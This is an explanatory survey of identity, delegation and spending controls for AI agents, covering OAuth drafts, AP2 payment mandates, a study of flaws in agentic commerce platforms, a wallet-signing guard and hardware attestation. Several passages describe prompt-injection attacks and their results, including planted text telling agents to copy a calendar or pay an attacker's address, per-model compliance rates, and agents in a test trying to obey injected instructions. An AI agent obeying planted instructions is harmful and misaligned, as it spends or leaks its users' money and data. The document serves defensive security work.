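Suppose Maria asks a trip planner to arrange a hotel. It delegates to a hotel agent, which delegates to a price checker.

| Agent | Permitted actions | Valid | Services |
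|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | Read calendar, search rooms, book a room | 09:00–17:00 | Calendar, hotel site |
| Hotel agent | Search rooms, book a room | 09:00–12:00 | Hotel site |
| Price checker | Search rooms | 09:00–10:00 | Hotel site |

If a hotel's description contains a hidden instruction to copy Maria's calendar, neither the price checker nor the hotel agent can obey it, because neither has access to the calendar. But narrowing limits only permissions, and doesn't filter the text that the price checker sends back up the chain. If that text repeats the hidden instruction, it may be read by the trip planner, which does have access to the calendar.

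The subset rule also doesn't control totals. If the trip planner may book one room and gives that permission to two helpers, each helper's grant is a proper subset of the planner's, but together they can book two rooms. Preventing this requires a shared count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that records each session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, so that two simultaneous bookings can't both pass before the count changes.

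One of the two main ways to enforce narrowing is token exchange, in which each agent requests a narrower token for its helper from the authorization server. The server can apply the company's rules and track the whole chain, but every delegation has to wait for the server.

The alternative is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. *Macaroons*, one such format, rely on a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a text to produce a code that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer, which knows a secret *K*, starts the chain, and each holder can add a restriction *c*:

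*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*), *s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

An agent that adds the restriction "search only" gives its helper the list of restrictions and the newest code, but not the previous code. The helper can add restrictions in the same way, but to remove one it would need the previous code, which it can't work out from the newest. The service knows *K*, so it can recompute the chain and check every restriction on the list. *Biscuits*, a newer format with the same purpose, use public-key signatures, so a service can check them without sharing a secret with the issuer.

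Both methods prevent a grant from growing, but they don't ensure that the first grant was right. In some of the systems the survey covers, a language model chooses the scope by comparing the task description with the available permissions, and a mistake at this stage affects every later token.

### Revoking the chain

Suppose Maria cancels the trip planner's access at 09:30. If the hotel site checks every token with the authorization server, the hotel agent and the price checker both fail at their next request. If the site verifies tokens itself, as it can with Macaroons, the price checker's token still works until 10:00 and the hotel agent's until 12:00, so the hotel agent could book a room two hours after Maria cancelled.

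South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved. One partial answer is the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets an issuer notify services within moments that an account or session is no longer valid. The hotel site has to subscribe to these messages and act on them. Another is to limit the number of uses. If the price checker's token permits 20 searches, nobody can run more than 20 with it, even if revocation comes late, though the site must keep count.

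Maria might instead cancel only the hotel agent. The price checker should then lose its access, while the trip planner keeps its own. This is harder if several agents have given the price checker work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that treats delegations as links in a graph. VERA removes the cancelled link, but a shared agent keeps its access as long as there is still at least one independent path to it from an authorized source. For safety, the agent should keep only the permissions that the remaining paths give it.

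Cancelling a token also doesn't remove the agent's registration. South warns that a compromised agent may remain dormant after its credentials stop working and recommends deleting its identity from every connected system. Revoking access can't undo what the agent has already done. The hotel may have charged for the room, and a copy of the calendar may remain in the agent's memory.

### The IETF draft: agents as workloads

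Kasselman and colleagues combine many of these mechanisms in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth. The six authors work for AWS, OpenAI and four security companies. They describe the functions that an *Agent Identity Management System* (AIMS) should have. One or more products may provide these functions.

The draft treats an agent as a *workload*, the industry's term for a running program that needs its own identity. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting of the workload identity working group, records the reasoning: "AI is software - we are not starting from scratch". Companies already give payroll programs and databases short-lived identities automatically, and the draft extends this practice to agents.

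Under AIMS, each agent has exactly one identifier, and its credentials must prove that it controls that identifier. These credentials must expire and should be short-lived. Before issuing or renewing one, the system checks the agent's software and the environment it runs in. The draft forbids giving the model access to any credential, which in effect requires something like a broker. It also calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity", because anyone holding one can use it, and because the keys don't identify the caller and are hard to replace.

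The draft is a reasonable summary of good practice, but it leaves gaps. Many services accept only an API key. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them that checks the agent's modern token and substitutes the key the service expects. The draft also permits one kind of bearer token, provided it is short-lived, so a thief could use a copy for a few minutes or hours. It makes storing keys in protected hardware optional.

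The draft says that services *may* subscribe to revocation notices but does not require them to. A service that receives a notice must enforce the revocation without undue delay. One that never subscribes breaks no rule and may continue to accept the revoked token until it expires.

The draft's largest omission is how a request such as "sort out my expenses" becomes a list of permissions. It assumes that someone has already done this and places the step outside its scope. If the list allows more than the user intended, AIMS will still enforce it as written.

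### One company login for many services

An agent at work may need documents, a calendar and a customer database from three different companies, each with its own authorization server. Without a common arrangement, the employee has to approve each connection separately, or someone pastes in three API keys. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, known as ID-JAG, uses the company login that these services already trust:

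1. The employee logs in through the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins, and the provider issues a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The agent returns this statement to the provider and asks for access to, say, the document service.
3. If company policy allows it, the provider signs a *grant* addressed to the document service's authorization server.
4. The agent presents the grant there and receives an ordinary access token for the documents.

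The employee doesn't have to log in again, and the agent needs no permanent key for the document service. The company can also refuse future grants centrally, which is useful when an employee leaves or an agent misbehaves. Tokens already issued remain valid until they expire or are revoked separately.

This convenience has drawbacks. If someone stole the identity provider's signing key, every service that trusts the provider would be at risk, much as one stolen Microsoft key gave access to the email of many organisations. Company policy also replaces the consent page at each service, so an employee may not notice when a misled agent gains access to another service.

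ID-JAG works only where all the services trust the same identity provider. For other cases, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a more general method called identity chaining, but the authorization servers must still have some reason to trust one another. Neither method helps much when a consumer gives a shopping agent a password. NIST considers these cases harder because a business may be unable to tell the customer from the agent, and it expects people to keep sharing passwords until secure delegation is just as easy.

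### Where the proposals disagree

Tobin South and colleagues proposed *authenticated delegation* before the OpenID Foundation paper. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* summarises proposals of this kind as linking the user, the agent and the permitted scope through existing login standards. AIMS starts with the running program and adds the user when there is one, whereas authenticated delegation starts with the user's decision to hand over authority. For Maria's expenses, the results are nearly the same, since both put her and her agent in the token. However, AIMS records the agent in the token's client field, while the OpenID Foundation paper uses either the actor field or the authorized party field, so a service that checks the wrong field would miss the agent.

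The OpenID Foundation paper expresses more doubt than AIMS that workload identity is enough. Systems such as SPIFFE verify a program by inspecting the machines it runs on, which works when one company controls those machines. But a hotel can't inspect the servers that run a customer's AI travel agent. South also wants an agent's identity to include its model, version and abilities, so that a service can judge the risk. AIMS allows these details but doesn't require them.

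Both approaches leave some problems open. An agent in a team's chat channel may serve ten people with different permissions, and South finds no popular protocol for this. An agent told to shift an advertising budget might also make hundreds of changes within seconds, too many for anyone to sensibly approve one by one. South suggests that the user approve an instruction in plain language, which software then translates into strict rules. This saves the user time, but the rules the system enforces may not match the instruction the user approved.

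On balance, AIMS is the more practical guide for a company whose agents use its own systems, because most of what AIMS requires already exists. The doubts in the OpenID Foundation paper matter most for agents that work across organisations, where no single party can vouch for the software or revoke the whole chain of delegated access.

### What is finished and what is still a draft

The IETF has published token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP as standards, so developers can use them now. AIMS is still a draft. The workload identity working group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' text, and by 9 September 2026 had replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. In August, NIST still listed ID-JAG as an emerging standard.

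Several other proposals address similar problems. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), whose co-authors include people at Anthropic and OpenAI, describes how a service could accept all agents from one hosting platform without registering each one. The proposal covers only agents acting for themselves, not on a user's behalf, and has no formal standing at the IETF. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, notes that two unrelated proposals for agent authorization are both called AAuth. One extends OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Flanagan (2026) also cautions, in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, that discussion in the OAuth group doesn't make a proposal a standard. A company that builds on any of these drafts now may have to rebuild later.

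NIST's project on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a possible demonstration of how existing standards apply to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). It received over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November talk (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST followed with blog posts in August and October, the second of which was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the responses and an online resource hub. It still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments", and NIST has not yet published a draft project description.

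## Limiting what an agent can spend

A token that lets an agent book a hotel room usually sets no limit on the price. Payments need rules about amounts, recipients and time, especially where nobody can reverse a transfer.

### The master key and its alternatives

On Ethereum, a single private key controls the simplest kind of account, so whoever holds the key can empty the account. The holder can also sign an *allowance*, a standing permission for someone else to withdraw tokens. An attacker who controls the key for a minute can therefore take tokens weeks later.

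Agents often get such keys anyway. In a survey of AI agents for blockchains, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) warn that these agents often need users' private keys, which makes the agents a target. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who surveyed agents that trade and pay, describe OpenClaw as an example of software in which the model either controls private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign.

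Delegated authority is much safer if a *smart-contract account* holds the money. A smart contract is a program that runs on the blockchain, and this one checks every payment before making it. The owner keeps the master key and creates a second key pair for the agent, called a *session key*. The contract stores the public half of the session key together with its limits. It accepts a payment of amount *a* to recipient *r* at time *t* only if the session key signed it and

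*r* ∈ *R*, *a* ≤ *m*, *S* + *a* ≤ *B* and *t* ≤ *T*.

Here *R* is the list of allowed recipients, *m* the most the agent may spend in one payment, *S* what it has spent so far, *B* its total budget and *T* the expiry time. After each payment the contract adds *a* to *S*.

Suppose a session key lets an agent pay only two data suppliers, up to $20 per purchase and $100 for the week, and expires on Friday. A thief who copies the key on Wednesday, when the agent has spent $70, can spend at most $30, and only at those two suppliers. The owner can also cancel the key without moving the money.

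Spending rules can leave gaps. A limit on transfers won't stop a thief who signs an allowance for another account to withdraw funds, unless the contract limits allowances too. A list of approved recipients works well for paying suppliers but less well for trading on an exchange, where the agent may get too little back for its money.

It also matters where a rule takes effect, because that determines who could change or bypass it.

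| Where the rule is | What enforces it | Who could change or bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The model, if it complies | Anyone whose text the model reads |
| The agent's program | Ordinary code on the agent's machine | Anyone who controls that machine, sometimes including the agent |
| A wallet company's server | The company's code, before it signs | The company, or anyone who takes over the customer's administrator login |
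| A smart-contract account | The computers that process the blockchain's transactions | Whoever has the owner's key or a key that can replace the contract's code |
| A signed payment mandate | The companies that handle the payment | Nobody can edit it unnoticed, but a company may fail to check it |

The contract must not let the session key change the spending limits. Otherwise, planted text could lead the agent to raise its own budget and then spend it. In the Grok case, the attacker reportedly sent the wallet a token that may have lifted its transfer limits.

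Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the aim of such limits is to increase the number of actions people can safely delegate, rather than to give agents as much freedom as possible. A session key capped at $100 fits this aim because it lets an agent buy data unattended without risking the rest of the owner's wallet.

### One purchase under AP2

Card payments need a different method because the money is not in a contract that the customer controls. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the customer sign the limits, and the companies involved in the payment check them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers for $199 while the customer is away:

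1. **The customer signs the limits.** The shopping agent drafts two *open mandates*. The checkout mandate permits one pair of these shoes from one named shop. The payment mandate permits up to $200, payable to that shop. A *trusted surface*, a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model, shows both to the customer. The customer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
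2. **The shop signs the cart.** The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed document with the shoes, the price of $199 and the terms of sale. Call this document *C*.
3. **The agent signs the purchase.** The agent uses its own key to sign two *closed mandates*, one for the cart and one for the payment. Both contain the fingerprint H(*C*), so neither works for a different cart.
4. **The card's keeper checks the payment.** A *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet that stores the customer's card, receives the payment mandates. It checks the signatures, confirms that the shop is allowed and that $199 is within the limit, and releases a payment token for this purchase.
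5. **The shop completes the sale.** The shop checks the checkout mandates against its cart. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same cart. Both send back signed receipts.

If the customer is present, the process is shorter, because the customer can approve the finished cart and no open mandate is needed.

AP2 assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a possible attacker. Planted text might lead the agent to try another shop or a $900 pair of shoes, but the purchase would fail at step 4 or 5. The agent could still pay $199 for a pair the same shop had sold for $150 that morning.

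Repeat purchases are harder to prevent. A misled agent might sign two purchases under one open mandate, each within the limits. Under the specification, the agent's developers are supposed to prevent this with ordinary code that the model can't influence. Credential providers and payment processors may also reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. The safeguard therefore depends partly on software from the party treated as untrusted in AP2.

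### What the signatures prove to a bank

If the customer later tells the bank that the purchase was a mistake, an investigator following AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* collects the mandates and receipts, checks the signatures, recomputes H(*C*) and confirms that it matches the payment.

| Document | Who signed it | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The customer's trusted surface, or the agent's company | Which limits the signer recorded as approved |
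| Cart | The shop | What the shop offered, and at what price |
| Closed mandates | The agent | Which cart and payment the agent's key approved |
| Receipts | The shop and the payment processor | Whether they accepted the purchase |

Together, the signed documents show whether the payment stayed within the recorded limits, and altering one afterward invalidates its signature. The bank still can't tell whether the customer read the screen, whether the agent chose sensibly or whether the shoes arrived.

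The strength of the evidence depends on who signed the open mandates. In one version, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an independent issuer gave the customer. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after asking the customer. If the customer denies approving anything, the bank has only that company's word, and the company may have a reason to defend its agent.

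The evidence also has to reach the bank. AP2 protects privacy by sending the list of items to the shop and the payment details to the credential provider and the card network. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an online shopping protocol that AP2 works with, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. In a dispute, the shop or the agent has to supply the checkout mandate, and AP2 has no automatic way to request it. AP2 also does not specify who bears the loss.

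PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that shops, card issuers and card networks do not normally share information about what a customer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, to develop further. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agent purchases need verifiable proof of a person's authorization and its limits. Many descriptions of AP2 predate the current version, v0.2. FARIGATE, whose software checks AP2 mandates, notes that accounts of v0.1 describe separate intent, cart and payment mandates. Version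 0.2 has only checkout and payment mandates, each of which can be open or closed.

### Thirty-three flaws in three platforms

Signed limits protect a customer only if the software checks them. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) looks for missing checks in three systems. The first, CoralOS, is a server that coordinates agents and pays them in cryptocurrency. The second, Fetch.ai's uAgents, is a framework for programming agents that find and message one another. The third is AP2's v0.2.0 reference code, the sample programs that show developers how to implement the protocol.

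Louck distinguishes *structural* attacks from *semantic* ones. Whichever language model the agent uses, there is a way to carry out a structural attack that succeeds with probability 1, provided that the attacker has the position the attack assumes, such as running a dishonest service or reading the server's logs. A semantic attack has to mislead the model, so its success depends on which model the agent uses.

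The study lists 33 structural flaws, one of which is a chain of three others. It groups the remaining 32 under five root causes and uses a sixth for semantic attacks.

| Root cause | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts registry entries without checking who wrote them | 3 | A false entry redirects an agent's messages |
| Software takes a payment address from an untrusted source | 3 | A dishonest server supplies the attacker's wallet address |
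| Credentials are where others can read them | 4 | An unencrypted file contains wallet keys |
| Checking and paying are separate steps | 9 | Two requests redeem the same payment token |
| Software doesn't enforce who may do what | 13 | A shop's checkout function requires no login |
| Planted descriptions mislead the model | Not counted separately | A service's description includes a false payment instruction |

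The grouping is loose in places. For example, the nine flaws in the fourth row include a missing limit on message size, which has little to do with the order of checking and paying.

A Fetch.ai agent looks up another agent's web address in a central registry before contacting it. The agent's software library doesn't verify that the address it receives belongs to that other agent. Louck installed the real library and pointed it to a false registry, and the agent sent the attacker's server a message containing a dummy payment credential. A real attacker would have to take over the registry's domain or its internet traffic, which the test did not attempt.

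When CoralOS hires an agent on another server, it asks that server where to send the money and uses whatever address the server returns. Louck tested this step in the current version, 1.4.0, against a dishonest server, and CoralOS accepted the attacker's address as the recipient. The test stopped before any payment because the service that hands out free test coins limited Louck's requests.

Fetch.ai's framework saves an agent's identity key and wallet key in an unencrypted file. Any program that can read the file can impersonate the agent and empty its wallet. A related bug can lose the agent's money without an attack. When an agent first starts, the framework generates one wallet key for immediate use but saves a different one. After a restart, the agent has a new address, and nobody can spend money sent to the old one.

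AP2's sample shop, written in Python, offers agents five functions, including one that completes a purchase. None of them requires a login or a mandate, so anyone who can reach the server can call them. The same code also skips the certificate check if the file of trusted certificates is missing, and then accepts mandates that anyone could have signed.

Most of the flaws in CoralOS have strong evidence behind them. For the other two systems, Louck relied mainly on reading code.

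| Platform | Flaws | Louck ran the attack | Louck showed the flaw from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoralOS | 11 | 9, including the chain | 2 |
| Fetch.ai uAgents | 8 | 1, the hijacked lookup | 7, including the lost wallet key, which Louck also reproduced |
| AP2 v0.2.0 | 14 | 1, the open checkout | 13 |

Reading code can prove that a check is missing, but not that any shop runs the flawed code. AP2's samples use mock payment services, and Google's reward programme for security reports declined Louck's AP2 findings. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted AP2 implementation in early 2026. The AP2 flaws are best read as mistakes developers may copy, rather than as vulnerabilities in payments people make today.

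Three of the 14 AP2 flaws, including the open checkout, occur only in the Python samples, and the Go version handles them correctly. Eight occur in both. Louck attributes the other three to the protocol itself, which, for example, doesn't enforce limits on who receives the money. AP2's documentation lets a mandate include a list of allowed recipients, which companies must then check, but the list is optional.

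Louck reports a 100% success rate for the structural attacks tested live. This figure assumes that the attacker already controls the registry, the remote server or whatever else the attack requires, so it doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed. Switching to a better model would not prevent these attacks, because the model doesn't make the decision that determines whether they succeed.

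In the structural half of one CoralOS attack, a false marketplace entry always reaches the agent. The semantic half is the entry's description, which says that company rules require payment to a particular address. Louck tested whether eight models would comply, with 180 trials each. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always did, Mistral Large did in 99% of trials, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. These models are from earlier generations, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. They still illustrate the distinction between the two halves, because the same false entry succeeded anywhere from never to always, depending on the model.

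### Two payments from one budget

The flaws in the fourth row of the root-cause table affect spending limits most directly. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 sends two requests for 60 at the same moment. Two copies of the payment program, *A* and *B*, handle one each.

| Step | What happens | Budget on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* reads the budget: 100 | 100 |
| 2 | *B* reads the budget: 100 | 100 |
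| 3 | *A* finds that 60 ≤ 100 and pays | 100 |
| 4 | *B* finds that 60 ≤ 100 and pays | 100 |
| 5 | *A* records 100 − 60 | 40 |
| 6 | *B* records 100 − 60 | 40 |

Two copies of an agent each spend 60 from a shared budget of 100. Together they have spent 120, but the record shows 40 left, so the agent could spend another 40. Each copy followed the rule using the number it had, but the second read the budget before the first had updated it. This error is called a *race condition*.

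Louck measured a similar race with a reproduction of AP2's store of payment tokens, each of which should work only once. The program checks whether the token has been used, makes the payment and then marks the token as used. With one copy of the program, no token worked twice in 200 trials. With two copies, 30% of tokens worked twice when the gap between checking and marking was 0.1 milliseconds, and 57% did when it was 2 milliseconds. When Louck made both copies start at exactly the same time, every token worked twice.

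These rates apply to this test set-up, and a real shop's would depend on its servers. But a fraudster with several tokens doesn't need a high rate. If each token has a 30% chance of working twice, independently of the others, someone with ten tokens has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one free purchase.

A spending limit has to check the budget and deduct the payment in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests for 60 could both pass against a remaining budget of 100. A database can prevent this with an instruction that deducts 60 only if at least 60 remains. The first request then leaves 40, and the second fails. Smart-contract accounts on Ethereum avoid this race because the network processes transactions in order, so the account checks the second payment against the updated total.

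### The proposed gateway

Louck proposes a gateway called PCAT, which sits between agents and payment services. The services' own code can stay as it is, but agents must add proof of their identity to some requests. The gateway makes five kinds of checks:

- It rejects registry replies without a valid signature.
- It requires proof that a payment address belongs to the party claiming it.
- It blocks forged browser requests and unsafe redirects, and warns if a web address contains a credential.
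- It checks and deducts budgets in one step.
- It lets only approved callers use sensitive functions, such as completing a purchase.

When two requests tried to redeem the same token through the gateway, exactly one succeeded in each of 200 trials. Four gateways sharing one database also allowed no double-spending in 200 trials, as expected, since the database won't mark the same token as used twice.

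The gateway stopped Louck's test attacks that stemmed from four of the five structural root causes, and it blocked none of 10,000 harmless requests. Its checks took a fraction of a millisecond. It could only warn about credentials kept where others can read them.

These results cover less than they appear to. By Louck's count, 14 of the flaws lie outside the traffic the gateway can inspect, including the plaintext wallet keys and the skipped certificate check. The first check works only if registries start signing their replies. The second needs a service that looks up identities, and without one the gateway records the request and lets it through. Louck designed both the attacks and the defence, and recommends an independent review before anyone relies on the defence.

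### Checking a transaction that hasn't happened yet

A single-step budget check removes the gap between checking and paying on one company's servers. Blockchain payments have another gap, between when a wallet signs a transaction and when the network carries it out. Some wallets simulate a transaction and show the user the predicted result, but the actual result can differ if, before the transaction takes effect, someone replaces the code of the contract the agent is paying or trades just ahead of the agent to worsen its price.

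Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, calls this *state drift* and proposes a guard against it. The agent can suggest transactions but doesn't have the key to sign them. For each suggestion, the guard does the following:

1. It runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records the effects on the wallet, including changes in balances, allowances and ownership.
2. It refuses the transaction if money would go to an individual's account that is not on the approved list, if an untrusted party would keep an allowance, or if something the wallet owns would change hands.
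3. It gives the effects and the spending policy to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. The solver looks for any prices within 0.5% of the current ones at which the transaction would break the policy. If it finds some, the guard refuses and reports them. If none exist, the policy holds for every price in that range.
4. It sets minimum results for the real transaction, such as "the wallet must receive at least 99% of the expected amount". The solver then proves that any outcome that meets these minimums also satisfies the policy.
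5. It signs the transaction with the minimums attached. The wallet, a smart-contract account, carries out the transaction and checks the results in one step. If any minimum is missed, the whole transaction is undone.

The policy limits the unexplained loss *L*, the value that leaves the wallet without coming back in another form or going to an approved recipient. In the tests the limits were

*L* ≤ 0.03*V* + $25 and *W* + *L* ≤ $5,000,

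where *V* is the value sent out, apart from approved payments, and *W* is the loss so far in the session. If an agent trades $10,000 of one token for $9,820 of another, *L* is $180. The first limit allows $325, so the trade passes.

Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Attackers' total gain |
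|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Fixed list of approved contracts, functions and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and solver, without minimum results | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the situation changed after the check. The version of the guard without minimum results missed all 50, but the attacker gained nothing in any of them against the full guard. The wallet undid the transaction in 40. In the other ten, the attacker could read the minimums in advance but found no profitable way to exploit the margin they left.

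Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the 93.6% does not estimate how the guard would perform against real attackers. The 50 drift scenarios are more informative because they compare two versions of the same guard, and only the version with minimum results stopped the attacks. The protection added a median of 46% to transaction fees, which would be between $0.10 and $3.08 at the prices Ghosh considers. Each check took about 0.16 seconds.

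Ghosh also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, review transactions from 120 of the scenarios. It stopped 58.3% of the attacks, with or without the simulated results, compared with 93.3% for the guard on the same scenarios. The simulated results sometimes made the model worse at stopping attacks. When the attacker replaced a contract's code after the check, the model approved two of the five transactions without the simulated results and all five with them, because the results looked normal. But the model did identify risks that the guard doesn't check for, such as large trades for which the agent had set no minimum price.

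### Twenty episodes with real agents

In the scripted scenarios, the agent has already been misled. To find out what real agents would propose, Ghosh gave the same ten wallet tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku. Six of the tasks contained planted instructions.

Neither model fell for a false invoice or a fake exchange. Both tried to deposit money in a fake *bridge* (bridges move funds between blockchains), and the guard refused both deposits. Haiku reported that it had also tried to follow two other planted instructions, to claim a fake giveaway and to hand over ownership of a contract. A safety filter in the program that ran the agent blocked these attempts before they reached the guard.

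The guard stopped only two injected transactions in these 20 episodes, both using the same fake bridge trick. That is too few to estimate a success rate, and the agents knew they were on a test system, which may have made them more careful. The example is still useful because a deposit into a fake bridge looks just like a deposit into a real one. The guard refused the deposits because money left the wallet and nothing came back.

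A real bridge has the same immediate effect, so the guard would refuse it too. The owner would have to add real bridges to a list of approved destinations, and the protection would then depend on the quality of that list.

### Payments that the rules allow

In all nine attacks that got past the guard in the scripted tests, the attacker ran an exchange that paid slightly too little, and the agent made 20 to 30 trades there. Each trade lost about 1.8%, which the policy allowed. Ghosh concedes that the guard can't distinguish such an attack from unlucky trading. The session budget stopped the trades after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760. Without the guard, the attacker would have gained $5,700 to $10,800.

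The solver correctly proved that each trade complied with the policy, but the owner didn't want any of the trades. A rule can refer only to things the software can measure, such as the amount, the recipient and the time. Whether the owner would have wanted the payment depends on facts that are often missing from the transaction, such as why the agent chose that exchange.

Tighter limits reduce the loss but also block more legitimate payments. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, and the guard allowed 183 of the 200. Nine of the 17 refusals occurred because ordinary trading fees had used up the session budget. The budget also resets each session, so an attacker who goes unnoticed for ten sessions could take nearly $50,000. Similarly, a limit of $500 a day allows a loss of $15,000 in a month.

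Limiting an agent to a list of approved recipients is often more effective than limiting amounts, since an attacker gains nothing from a payment to a listed recipient such as the owner's landlord. A list would have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet, which a limit on amounts would only have made smaller. But an agent that shops around or pays new suppliers can't work from a fixed list. Its owner has to set a budget they can accept losing or personally approve each new recipient.

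## Keeping the agent's key in hardware and proving what uses it

Spending limits and narrowly scoped tokens reduce what a thief can do with an agent's key, but they don't stop the thief from copying it. Hardware can. It can also give a remote service evidence of which software is using the key, which a signature alone doesn't provide.

### What each kind of hardware protects

A *secure element*, the kind of chip in bank cards and Ledger's signing devices, never releases the private keys it holds. It has no information about the computer it is connected to, so it signs whatever it receives unless someone has to approve the request first.

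A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a chip in most modern PCs. It also holds keys, and in addition it records which software the computer has started. The TPM keeps this record in special registers whose final value depends on the exact sequence of programs loaded, as explained by Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. When program *c*ᵢ is about to load, the register changes from *P*ᵢ₋₁ to

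*P*ᵢ = H(*P*ᵢ₋₁, H(*c*ᵢ)),

where H is the fingerprint function. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program can't erase the evidence that it loaded. This works only if each program measures the next one before starting it. In an example from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, start-up code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the core of the operating system.

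The enclave in AEGIS, the sealed router, is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates running code and its data from the rest of the machine. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, which protects the data even if an attacker controls the operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint data and keys, and that cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing".

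| Hardware | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure element | The private key | The software that decides what to sign |
| TPM | The private key and the record of what the computer started | The agent and its data while running |
| TEE | The private key, the agent's code and its data while running | What the agent reads from outside and what it sends out |

A computer can use several of these together. Otsuka and colleagues describe the TPM as a complement to the TEE, because the TPM records how the host machine started and the TEE isolates what runs on it.

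Any of this hardware keeps the private key out of *D*, the data that the host computer can read, so a thief with a copy of *D* cannot answer a fresh challenge. The argument that a copied agent passes every check no longer holds, because it depended on the key being in *D*. Malware on the machine may still get the chip to sign, so a service also needs to know which software can use the key.

### Remote attestation step by step

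In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the machine that ran the agent also generated the report on the agent's model and tools. In any such self-report, Sokolov writes, "the witness is also the suspect." With *remote attestation*, the report comes from hardware whose contents the operator can't rewrite.

The usual terms come from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the IETF published. The *attester* is the machine under examination, the *verifier* judges its evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict. A hotel could verify agents itself or leave this to a specialist. The process has five steps:

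1. The verifier sends a fresh random number *n*.
2. The attester's hardware combines *n* with a measurement *m* of the software and a fingerprint of the agent's public key *pk*.
3. The hardware signs the result with its own private key *k*, whose public half the manufacturer has certified:

   *R* = (*n*, *m*, H(*pk*)), *s* = Sign(*k*, *R*).

4. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate and the signature. It also checks that *n* is the number it just sent, that *m* is on its list of approved measurements, and that H(*pk*) matches the key the agent presents.
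5. If everything matches, the relying party can accept requests that the agent signs with the private half of *pk*.

| Part of the report | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|
| Signature *s* and the manufacturer's certificate | A program writes its own report and claims to be any software it likes |
| Random number *n* | An attacker alters the machine and then presents a report from before the change |
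| Measurement *m* | Someone runs a different model or removes a safety check |
| Fingerprint H(*pk*) | An attacker attaches an honest machine's report to the attacker's own key |

In the last attack, an attacker without an approved machine can forward the verifier's question to a machine that is approved and return its genuine report. If the report doesn't name a key, the verifier will then accept messages signed by the attacker.

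But the fingerprint doesn't prove that the private key stays in the hardware. Either the chip has to certify that it created the key and won't release it, as TPMs can, or the verifier has to trust the measured software to protect the key.

Sokolov tested these checks with a TPM simulated in software. The signed report contained a random number and a fingerprint of the agent's recorded action, and one register held a label in place of a measurement of real model files. The verifier accepted an unaltered report, flagged one with a different value in that register, and rejected both a replayed report and a forged action attached to a genuine report. Each case ran once with made-up data, so the experiment shows that the protocol can work but doesn't measure its security. Sokolov notes that many deployments don't measure the model, and in those a valid report doesn't show which model is running.

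### The guarantees an agent identity needs

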